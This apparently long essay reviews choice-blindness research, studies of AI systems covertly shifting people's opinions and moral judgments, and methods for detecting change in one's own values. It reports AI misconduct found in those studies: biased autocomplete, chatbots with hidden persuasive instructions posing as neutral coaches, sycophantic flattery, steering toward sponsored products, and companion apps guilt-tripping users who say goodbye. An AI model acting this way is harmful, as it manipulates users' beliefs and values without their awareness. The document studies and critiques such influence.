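A person who sees an answer she doesn't recognise has to decide who made the mistake. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trust in the experimenter affects that decision. In the first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which swapped their choice three times. They could report a swap by pressing a button marked "I chose the other card". After the first swap, some students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or admitted that he didn't really know how.

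Before the error, students in every group reported between 11% and 15% of the swaps. After it, 44% of those with the incompetent researcher reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those with the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the third swap, the groups no longer differed reliably. Two further experiments, with 41 and 442 people, introduced the doubts before the task began, through an actor's gossip in the waiting room or an online welcome message. People given these doubts again reported the first swap more often, but the difference faded.

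Marchant and colleagues suggest that a mismatch gives people a faint sense of error, which they report only if it is strong enough. A weaker sense of error would be enough if they believed that the experimenter makes mistakes. Consistent with this, people who doubted the experimenters in the last two experiments also pressed the button slightly more often when nothing had changed. Even with these doubts, people reported fewer than half of the swaps. The results don't show whether the doubts helped people notice swaps or only encouraged them to speak up.

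Trust could have a similar effect outside the laboratory. If Dennis misquotes his friend Ruth, she may feel that something is off. But if she thinks he has a good memory and no reason to lie, she will probably decide that she has forgotten the conversation. People who distrust a friend are better placed to notice when he misquotes them, but they are also more likely to accuse him wrongly.

### Wrong about the view, or changed without knowing it?

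Suppose a participant in the park opposed email surveillance, missed the reversal and then gave three good reasons for allowing it. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett ask what she has got wrong. She may still oppose surveillance and be mistaken about her own view. Or she may now support it, in which case she is right about what she thinks but wrong to believe she thought so all along.

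They argue that the second description fits at least some cases, especially moral and political ones. They think we need a good reason to tell someone who sincerely states and defends a view that she doesn't hold it, and that her having said something else earlier isn't enough. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, between 41% and 47% of the answers that people had wrongly accepted were still on the false side of the midpoint after a week, which suggests that some people had changed their minds.

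By then, however, more than half of the accepted answers had returned to the original side. Those people may have changed their minds twice, or their views may never have changed. Results from another field are also mixed. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analysed what people said when they failed to detect a swap in their choices about investments and pensions. About 20% of the responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62% were consistent with the original preference. Grassi and colleagues add a third possibility, that some people knowingly change their minds when they see the other option and don't bother to mention it.

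The difference matters to Ruth because the two mistakes need different remedies. If she has only misdescribed her view, she may find out when she receives a real claim and can't bring herself to sign it, whereas if her view has changed, she will sign without discomfort. Either way, she would wrongly tell her sister that she had always thought so.

### From survey answers to values

Hall and colleagues considered two drastic responses to their results. One is to say that an opinion isn't real if its owner will defend the opposite minutes later, but then about half of the views people expressed on the most prominent moral issues of the day were not real, which the researchers found hard to accept. The other is to blame the nine-point scale, but their survey was an ordinary one, and researchers routinely draw conclusions from differences far smaller than 4.4 points. Hall told Scientific American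 that the study revealed "how open and flexible people can actually be", and that standard surveys capture the complexity of people's attitudes poorly.

Neither drastic response fits the later finding that people gave nearly the same answers after a week if nobody had interfered. Someone can give the same survey answer twice and still give it up when shown a false record of it.

People can defend a reversed answer without their values having changed, because one opinion can depend on several values. A participant who cares about both privacy and public safety could oppose surveillance on the form and then defend it without caring less about either. Someone asked to choose between following rules and weighing consequences probably does both in daily life, and may find it easy to defend either.

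In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues thought the same manipulation would probably work on values, but noted that nobody knew whether people could become more altruistic or fair by arguing for an answer they hadn't given. To find out, researchers would have to reverse people's answers about which of two values comes first, then see how they handle a real conflict between those values months later. They might tell Ruth, for example, that she had ranked loyalty above honesty, ask her to explain why, and check the expense claims she approved the following spring.

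## Do people notice when conversations with AI systems shift their values?

Dennis could influence Ruth only while she was in his car, but an AI system is available whenever she opens her laptop. Many people now use one as often as Ruth saw Dennis. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. Several studies from 2026 found that AI systems can change people's opinions, moral judgments and momentary priorities. It is less clear how often people notice these changes, partly because some researchers asked participants directly about influence and others asked only what they thought of the chatbot.

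### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Suppose Ruth is drafting a new expenses policy for her firm. She types "Small discrepancies should", and her word processor suggests "be settled informally between colleagues". She can accept the words by pressing a key, and the sentence will look like her own even though nobody has argued with her.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on AI writing suggestions with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help, some used a program that suggested phrases of about 24 words, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and some read a list of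 the AI model's arguments before writing unaided. People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions never accepted one, and their attitudes shifted too. This group was self-selected, which makes the comparison less reliable. But people who reject phrases praising the tests are probably more sceptical of testing to begin with, so the comparison may understate the effect on them.

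In the second experiment, researchers recorded the initial opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who saw biased suggestions shifted towards the position in the model's suggestions, while the control group's didn't shift. An earlier study led by Maurice Jakesch, one of the same researchers, found a similar effect with essays about social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

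Williams-Ceci and her colleagues asked people about bias and influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

These answers are good evidence that many people missed the bias, but weaker evidence that they missed its influence on them. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that a quarter of the writers moved by two points and the rest not at all. In the second case, most of the people who denied any influence would have been right. The averages don't show whether people who denied being influenced moved as much as people who admitted it. People whose views the suggestions have just shifted also find it hard to judge whether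 the suggestions were balanced, because they judge them from their new position.

### Why some warnings work

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

An experiment on political persuasion had a different result. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief without deceiving them. The researchers measured agreement with the belief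 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points among participants who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points among those who first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others also read about the political donations of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than without a warning. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

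In the conversations, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests how the warning worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might instead stop listening or dismiss what the chatbot told them, but found little sign of either. People who had seen the strongest warning also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and on average it did persuade them less.

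In the political experiment, ChatGPT openly disputed something each person believed, so they had something definite to answer. A writer using autocomplete has less opportunity to argue, because she can only accept or ignore each phrase, and any phrase she accepts becomes part of her own case.

A fourth group in the political experiment read a general warning that AI systems may be biased, which didn't mention a party. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than this one did. People may resist more when they think a source is working against their side.

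Vague warnings can still help when an AI model is openly arguing for a position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general caution that AI models can sound persuasive without being accurate or balanced, and found that it offered some protection when the model argued against people's existing views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect. A plain "AI" label could have told few people anything new, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

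Warning people that an AI system could be wrong also made them less likely to pick up its bias on a task with checkable answers. In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants used the proportion of dark or light cells in pictures of tissue to decide whether a patient was ill. The AI made recommendations, which participants could compare with the pictures.

These results suggest that a warning helps when people have an argument to answer or a recommendation to check. To test this properly, researchers would have to give the same warning to people arguing with a chatbot and to people writing with its suggestions. A warning may also change only what people think of the source. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier work in which disclosing AI involvement changed how people rated content more readily than what they selected or shared.

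Even the strongest partisan warning left nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect intact, and the persuasion it prevented would have moved people closer to economists' views. A similar warning about Dennis might have led Ruth to reject his good points along with the bad ones.

Knowing a subject well, or knowing how AI works, may not be enough for people to notice how AI influences them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for comments on her grant proposals and trusts herself to reject the bad ones. Requarth points out that she could reject every suggestion and still come away thinking about different questions. He also cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

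### Five minutes on a moral question

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to shift people's moral judgments in both directions. They asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating four of the scenes, participants discussed each with a chatbot for five minutes. After rating the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They then rated each scene again, and 47 of them rated the scenes a third time about two weeks later.

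The chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach, but its hidden instructions depended on the first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot emphasised harm and the duties that had been neglected. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. Only 26 of the people who returned had rated any of the scenes they discussed low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view.

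| Conversation | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew stronger. The growth is doubtful, since the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance. The claim that the effect lasted is also questionable, because the chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway.

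The researchers checked for this by splitting the scenes followed by unrelated chat into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed reliably within five minutes, so this tendency doesn't explain the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of these comparison scenes fell too, while ratings of the scenes people had discussed stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of scenes also narrowed, and because the check compares the second rating with the third, it doesn't show how much of the gap was left. For the low ratings, the same check was inconclusive.

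Even the immediate shift may have come from discussing the scenes rather than from persuasion in the usual sense, since the comparison group never discussed them. If talking about a scene for five minutes makes people see more sides of it, their ratings will move towards the middle regardless of the chatbot's aim. A better test would have the chatbot push some people away from the middle, or discuss the scene with no hidden aim.

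The evidence that participants were unaware is weaker still. Teng and colleagues asked them how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing they found it. The researchers infer from the two chatbots' similar scores that people didn't notice the influence. But people can like a chatbot even when they see that it is pushing them, and it is hard to say what they mean by calling a conversation about cats convincing. Participants had also rated the same scene only minutes earlier, so many may have known that they had changed their answer. The researchers could have asked them whether they knew.

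The study's title refers to moral values, but the ratings are moral judgments about particular acts. A participant might judge the manager less harshly because she now imagines that his relative was desperate for work, and still care as much about fairness as before. The punishment ratings fit this reading, because after the conversations that argued for leniency, participants rated the acts as less immoral but didn't reliably reduce the punishment they thought people deserved. Teng and colleagues suggest instead that punishment is a separate kind of response, and that the chatbot had no instructions to change it.

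### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people who discussed a dilemma with an AI model briefly gave more weight to personal interests than people who read a fixed text. This happened even though the model's instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth considering. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people in the same direction by similar amounts.

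Most of the shift came from values such as success and power, which rose by more than half a point compared with the group that read the text. People's ratings of how much they cared about others hardly changed. A participant who wondered whether the conversation had made her care less about other people could truthfully have answered no, but she would have missed the increase in a different value.

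The cause is uncertain. The conversations took several minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking. Rahman and colleagues suggest that AI models are biased towards the priorities of Western, individualist societies and passed these on. That would explain why models from three companies had similar effects, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

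Participants thought the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and learned its real purpose only at the end. After the conversation, they gave the model good ratings for the quality of its answers, how likeable and intelligent it seemed, and how much they trusted it. These ratings did not reliably predict whose priorities had shifted. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought their own priorities had changed, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed.

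People's advice resembled the replies they had received more closely than it resembled the same model's replies to someone else discussing the same dilemma, which is a possible sign of influence. But people whose advice showed more of this resemblance did not have larger shifts in their values.

A shift this brief would be easy to miss afterwards. Suppose Ruth discusses a disputed claim with a chatbot at 10:00, approves it at 10:15, and asks herself at noon whether her values have changed. She might correctly conclude that they are the same as yesterday. But her approval would stand, even though she gave it while her priorities were temporarily different.

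### Asking an AI who is in the right

Some people ask AI systems for moral verdicts in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. AI models classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. More than 95% of the main model's classifications were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, from none to severe, so a classification within one level could still confuse a mild case with a moderate one.

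The researchers looked for *value judgment distortion potential*, which arises when users hand their moral judgments over to the AI. Severe cases, in which a user did this systematically, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The researchers examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 1 for every 190 in the whole sample. Typically, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them. The AI called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or told users they deserved better, and users rarely disagreed.

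Potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it with the position of a doctor, who could mislead a patient but usually doesn't. An AI's verdict might also fit a person's values or help her see them more clearly. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs within the conversation, such as regret. They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, about 1 in 5,600, but no cases in which a person's value judgments had become distorted.

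The people who expressed regret had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written or coached. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They still had the values by which they judged the messages, and might have felt no regret if the AI had changed those values too. The method therefore works best when a person's values are intact. Sharma and colleagues accept that finding no distorted value judgments doesn't show that there were none, since people may not realise what has happened or may never return to tell the AI.

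In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion also received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or made a distorted value judgment, partly because regret was one of the signs. But when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval remained above average, perhaps because they still held those beliefs.

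The people who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, satisfaction is weak evidence that an influence was harmless. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found the same problem with shopping. In two experiments with 2,012 people, AI models steered participants towards sponsored products, and few noticed. Afterwards, participants could keep the product they chose or exchange it for a dollar in cash. Those the AI had persuaded kept theirs as often as everyone else. The paper concludes that the models had really convinced them. Another explanation is that the products were about equally good, so people had no reason to give up the one they were steered towards.

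### Flattery and long goodbyes

Flattery may explain some of that approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how people respond to *sycophantic* models, which readily agree with their users and praise them. People who discussed a conflict with such a model were less willing to resolve it than people who used a less flattering model. But they trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why its users were less willing to make peace.

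According to Requarth, people in this research often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". He also recounts a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people playing a guessing game. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing still felt better about themselves than people who received neutral comments, and thought the computer was more competent.

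People may also underestimate how much a chatbot is adapting to them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants noticed the chatbot's opinion moving closer to their own, but they perceived a much smaller shift than the researchers measured. Participants who had a personalised chatbot and those who had a standard one gave it similar ratings for sycophancy, around the middle of the scale.

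Flattery can make a change in someone's values harder to notice even when it didn't cause the change. If Ruth had asked a flattering chatbot in January whether honesty should come first, and in December whether a friend should come before a form, it would probably have agreed with her both times. A person who relies on such answers loses one of the ordinary ways of discovering a change, which is hearing someone object.

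Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, can also use emotional pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 chatbot replies to users who said goodbye, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the users, exchanging a few messages with the chatbot before writing something like "I think I'll log off now". The study sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, which included hinting at a reward for staying, suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if she hadn't said goodbye.

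A user could spot any of these tactics by rereading the message. She might find it harder to tell whether months of such goodbyes had made her feel obliged to keep the chatbot company. This part of the research used simulated users, so it shows what the apps do but not how people change.

### Which results concern lasting values?

Of the four main studies, only Rahman and colleagues' measured priorities among broad values, and the shift it found had faded within a single session. Teng and colleagues followed people for two weeks but measured judgments of eight scenes, and regression towards the middle makes it hard to tell how much of the change lasted. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes soon after people finished writing. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations that contain real moral questions, but they saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone's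 values over time.

Longer studies have begun to appear, but the outcomes they report are not values in this sense. In *Tailored to you*, people who used a chatbot over repeated sessions found it increasingly useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, though the researchers couldn't tell whether feeling closer made people disclose more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. People had made that choice immediately afterwards, so the researchers worried that the effect might fade and went on to study a month of daily conversations. That study also measured whom people prefer to talk to. Someone might come to prefer confiding in a chatbot because it is always available, and still value her friends as much as before.

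These findings still matter for values because, in Bardi and Goodwin's theory, a passing shift usually lasts only if similar cues keep recurring, and people who feel close to a chatbot may keep going back to it. To find out whether these people's values change, researchers would have to measure values before people began using a chatbot and again after months of use, and compare the results with those of similar people who didn't use one. Before showing participants their old answers, researchers would also have to ask whether their values had changed. Otherwise, people who hadn't noticed a change could infer it by comparing their old and new answers.

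## What can written records and repeated self-tests show?

Ruth wrote nothing down in January, but suppose that before the lifts began she had rated how far she put honesty ahead of loyalty, filled in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, and kept the dated pages. If her rating had been 8 out of 10, the page would still show an 8 in December, even if she had come to remember it as a 5.

A dated record of a person's answers about their values removes recall bias, provided that nobody has altered it. People's attitudes can shift towards a false record of their answers, so the record should be kept where others can't change it. If two answers differ, the person still has to work out whether the gap is bigger than chance would produce, and whether they mean the same thing by a word like "honesty" as they did when they wrote the earlier answer. The record also covers only the questions they thought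 to ask at the start.

### How far one person's score has to move

People who fill in the same questionnaire two weeks apart rarely give identical answers, even if nothing has happened to them in between. A psychotherapist whose client's score improves therefore can't be sure from the score alone that the client has changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a test for *reliable change*, a difference between two scores that is too large for measurement error to plausibly explain.

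The test needs two figures. One is the standard deviation (SD) of people's scores. The other is the questionnaire's reliability, which is how closely two sets of scores agree when nobody has changed, with 1 as perfect agreement. The typical error in a single score is then:

error in one score = SD × √(1 − reliability)

A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large. If nobody had changed, about 95% of differences would be within 1.96 times that error. Anything larger counts as reliable change:

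threshold = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

In Jacobson and Truax's example, an imaginary client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. A change must exceed 9.3 points to count as reliable, so the client's gain of 15 is reliable.

Schwartz gives the figures needed to do this for benevolence, the value that includes honesty and loyalty. Israeli students' scores on the six-point portrait scale had a standard deviation of 0.86. When students in Israel repeated the questionnaire after two weeks, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82. For students in Germany, who repeated it after six weeks, the correlation was 0.62. The table below assumes the same standard deviation for both groups.

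| Reliability | Error in one score | Threshold, one test at each end | Threshold, four tests at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (two weeks) | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 (six weeks) | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

With one test in January and one in December, Ruth's benevolence score would have to change by 1.0 to 1.5 points before she could distinguish the change from random error. She couldn't detect a shift of 0.3 to 0.4 points, like the one Rahman and colleagues found after conversations with AI models. A shift that small can be detected in a group's average because people's random errors mostly cancel out. In a group of 100 people, the typical error in the average change would be only 0.05 to 0.07 points.

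Ruth can use the same principle by testing herself more often. Averaging four tests halves the error, so four in January and four in December would halve the threshold. To detect a lasting shift of 0.35 points, she would need between 9 and 18 tests in each month. Averaging helps this much only if the errors are independent. It would help much less if she took all four tests in one gloomy week, or remembered on Thursday what she answered on Tuesday.

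The two thresholds differ partly because it is hard to measure a questionnaire's noise. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, note that researchers repeat questions both to estimate measurement error and to detect true change. If some of the German students really changed in six weeks, the 0.62 makes the questionnaire look noisier than it is. Longer gaps between tests make the problem worse. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* (Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 over a year for the four broad groups of values. If Ruth used those figures as reliabilities, she would be treating a year of real change as noise.

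### Why a small difference does not prove that nothing changed

If Ruth's two benevolence scores are identical and the threshold is 1.0, her true score could still have risen or fallen by up to about a point. Even if it had dropped by 1.0, she would have only about an even chance of seeing a reliable change. For a four-in-five chance, the true drop would have to be about 1.4 points, or 2.1 with the less reliable figure. The test is therefore better at confirming a large change than at showing that her values are intact.

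It can also raise false alarms. Someone who hasn't changed will cross the threshold about one time in twenty. If Ruth checks all ten values, she has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

A change can also be reliable without being important. Jacobson and Truax therefore added a second test. In one version, clients pass if they end up closer to the average for healthy people than to the average for people with the problem. Values have no equivalent test, because nobody has established a healthy range for loyalty. Ruth would have to decide for herself how large a loss of honesty would matter, and she would do better to decide in January, before the lifts could affect her judgment.

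### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose Ruth's score falls by 0.1 points a month. If she always compares it with January's, the average drop will pass the 1.0 threshold after eleven months, or the 1.5 threshold after fifteen. If she compares each month only with the one before, the drop will be just 0.1 every time, so she will never detect the trend this way.

People often use a moving baseline without meaning to. In February, Ruth might approve a taxi fare with no receipt. In May, she approves a dinner that was probably private, which seems only slightly worse than the taxi fare, and by September a false hotel claim seems only slightly worse than the dinner. She compares each new claim with the last exception she made rather than with what she would have refused in January.

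If she has twelve monthly scores, she can fit a straight line through all of them instead of comparing only the first and last, so that no single odd month matters much. With independent errors of the size in the table, a steady fall of about 0.06 to 0.09 points a month would be distinguishable from chance, so she would probably detect her fall of 0.1 within the year. But after answering the same questions twelve times, she might learn to repeat her earlier answers. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* lists practice effects among the unsettled issues in estimating reliable change.

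### The same score with a different meaning

None of this arithmetic would help if Ruth's understanding of the questions had changed. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change that can affect people's ratings. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, reproduce their definitions:

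- *Alpha change* is a change in the thing itself, while the person's scale and concept stay the same.
- *Beta change* involves a change in how the person uses the scale. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, give the example of someone who rates certain behaviour as a 2 and later rates the identical behaviour as a 3.
- *Gamma change* is a change in what the person takes the concept to be.

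Suppose Ruth marks "very much like me" beside a portrait of an honest person in both January and December, but by December she has slipped into Dennis's usage, in which honesty only means not lying to friends. She scores 6 both times, although she would now sign Dennis's false claims. Changing what the word means in this way is called gamma change. It would be beta change if she had kept the old definition but had come to think, after a year of Dennis's stories about real crooks, that someone who lets a few false claims through is still very honest.

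Bedeian and colleagues proposed correcting for beta change by asking people to rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. If the ideal ratings shift in a regular way between two surveys, the researcher assumes that people are using the scale differently and adjusts the earlier ratings to match. Bedeian and colleagues argue that ideal ratings can't show alpha change, because a person who alters her ideal has by definition redefined the concept.

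That may be reasonable for a survey of office teamwork, but values are themselves ideals. If Dennis had persuaded Ruth that people needn't be so honest, her ideal rating would fall, and the method could count the change she was looking for as an error in her use of the scale.

Detecting these changes is difficult even for researchers. Schmitt and colleagues tried three methods on 110 students' ratings of a course, collected before and after the first exam. Two methods led to reasonably similar conclusions about what had changed, but the third led to rather different ones.

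### Response shift

Medical researchers met the same problem when people with life-threatening illnesses reported a stable or improving quality of life. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the values questionnaire) defined *response shift* as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the three forms of this shift. In *recalibration*, a man who rated his chronic back pain 5 out of 10 rates the same pain 3 after an attack of kidney pain gives him a new idea of the worst pain imaginable. In *reprioritisation*, someone judging her quality of life after a car crash may come to care more about friendships than physical abilities. In *reconceptualisation*, someone who has been depressed may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

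All three make it harder for a doctor to tell whether a treatment worked. Ruth is trying to detect reprioritisation, and the other two could hide it. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies that used qualitative methods, found that reconceptualisation commonly occurred alongside reprioritisation. If people's values behave like their ideas of health, Ruth would be most likely to redefine honesty while moving it down her ranking.

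The shifts researchers measure are usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Most had found some response shift, but it appeared in only 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested. Recalibration typically moved average scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. On the benevolence scale that would be about 0.2 points, well below Ruth's threshold. However, an average can hide large changes in a few people, and these studies concern health rather than values.

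### The puzzle of the then-test

One popular way to detect response shift is to ask people to rate their past selves again. In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Vanier and colleagues recount that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard thought they had started judging themselves by a different standard. He proposed a *then-test*, in which people rate how they are now and then immediately rate how they were before. Since they presumably use the same standard for both ratings, the difference should show how much they have really changed.

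Suppose Ruth rated her honesty 8 in January and rates it 4 in December. For the then-test, she looks back and rates her January honesty 5. On Howard's interpretation, she has become less honest by only one point, and the other three points come from her stricter standards. Research on recall bias suggests another interpretation, that she has dropped by four points but remembers her January self as less honest than she was. Both interpretations fit the three ratings, so the ratings alone can't show how much her honesty declined during her year with Dennis.

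In the then-test's defence, it asks people to judge their past selves afresh, not to remember an old answer. Schmitt and colleagues cite research by Howard's group in which objective ratings of change agreed better with the then-test than with the original first rating. After a course teaches people what good listening involves, they may well judge their earlier listening more accurately.

Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested the method's assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions about their quality of life. The patients answered before radiotherapy and again about six weeks later, at the end of treatment, when they also took the then-test. The method depends on patients using similar standards for the two sets of ratings they give on that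 last day. But their standards of comparison differed in 83 pairs of those ratings, compared with 70 pairs of ordinary ratings given six weeks apart.

Their memories were unreliable too. Only 60 of the 162 then-test answers referred to the same period and described it in the same way as the patient had at the time. The same score could also mean different things. One woman said she was "a little" tired at the end of treatment, meaning that she ran out of energy when jogging. She also said she had been "a little" tired before treatment, but by this she meant that she had felt tense and out of balance.

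The study was small, and asking people about an earlier period invites them to compare it with the present. Still, it undermines the assumption that two ratings share a standard because a person gives them on the same day. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* used the then-test with knee surgery patients in 2026. It acknowledges that no valid method has yet separated recalibration from recall bias. It counted only discrepancies of at least a tenth of the scale as meaningful, which excludes small errors, but recall strongly biased towards the present could easily produce a larger discrepancy.

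People may doubt an old rating even when they have it in front of them. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a hypothetical patient, Bill, who rated his pain 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards. When he sees both numbers, he decides the first should have been a 6. The example is meant to illustrate recalibration, but Bill might also have forgotten how much it hurt. Similarly, Ruth might look at her 8 from January and think she had been showing off. She should leave the 8 as it is and write her doubts beside it with the new date.

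### What to write down

People can best guard against a change in what they mean by "honesty" by recording more than the word. Ratings are quick and cover many values, and researchers know roughly how noisy they are. But the ratings can all rise together, and a benevolence score doesn't show whether a person puts honesty or loyalty first.

People have to choose between their values when they divide a fixed amount among them. In one method that Sawatzky and colleagues describe, patients name the five areas most relevant to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them. If Ruth did this with her values, she could give ten more points to loyalty only by taking ten from something else. But what the points mean depends on the instructions. In another method, patients get 12 tokens and are asked to put more on the areas most in need of improvement, so someone whose marriage is going well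 might give it few tokens even though she treasures it.

Specific dilemmas depend less on abstract words. In January Ruth could write: "A friend of twelve years claims expenses for a hotel night he spent at home. I am certain the claim is false, and nobody else will check. Do I sign?" She could then vary the amount and record the largest false claim she would approve. If her limit is £0 in January and £300 in December, she has learned something that her portrait scores would miss. No one has published the reliability of Ruth's test, so she should answer the questions two or three times in January to see how much her answers vary when nothing has changed. In December, she should answer them again before looking at her old answers.

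Ruth can also use these cases to check for shifts in meaning, by rating how honest the person who signs is as well as judging what that person should do. If she rates the same bookkeeper as much more honest in December than in January, her concept or standard of honesty has probably changed. If she still calls the bookkeeper dishonest but now thinks the bookkeeper should sign, her priorities have more likely changed. She won't always be able to distinguish the two kinds of change this clearly, but her answers give her more evidence than a then-test would.

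Written reasons help to distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs. Suppose Ruth wrote in January that she would refuse because a junior clerk would get the blame. If she later learns that the clerk would be safe, a different answer in December may reflect that new fact rather than a change in her values. But the reasons she wrote down may not be what moved her, since people sometimes sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices.

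Records of time and money are useful because banks, calendars and expenses systems keep them automatically, and Ruth didn't write them to look good. They still need careful reading. Schwartz points out that going to church can express a preference for tradition, conformity, security and benevolence over pleasure, novelty and independence, so a diary full of Sunday services doesn't show which of the first four a person cares about most. Spending also depends on what a person can afford, so someone whose rent has doubled may give less to charity without having become less generous.

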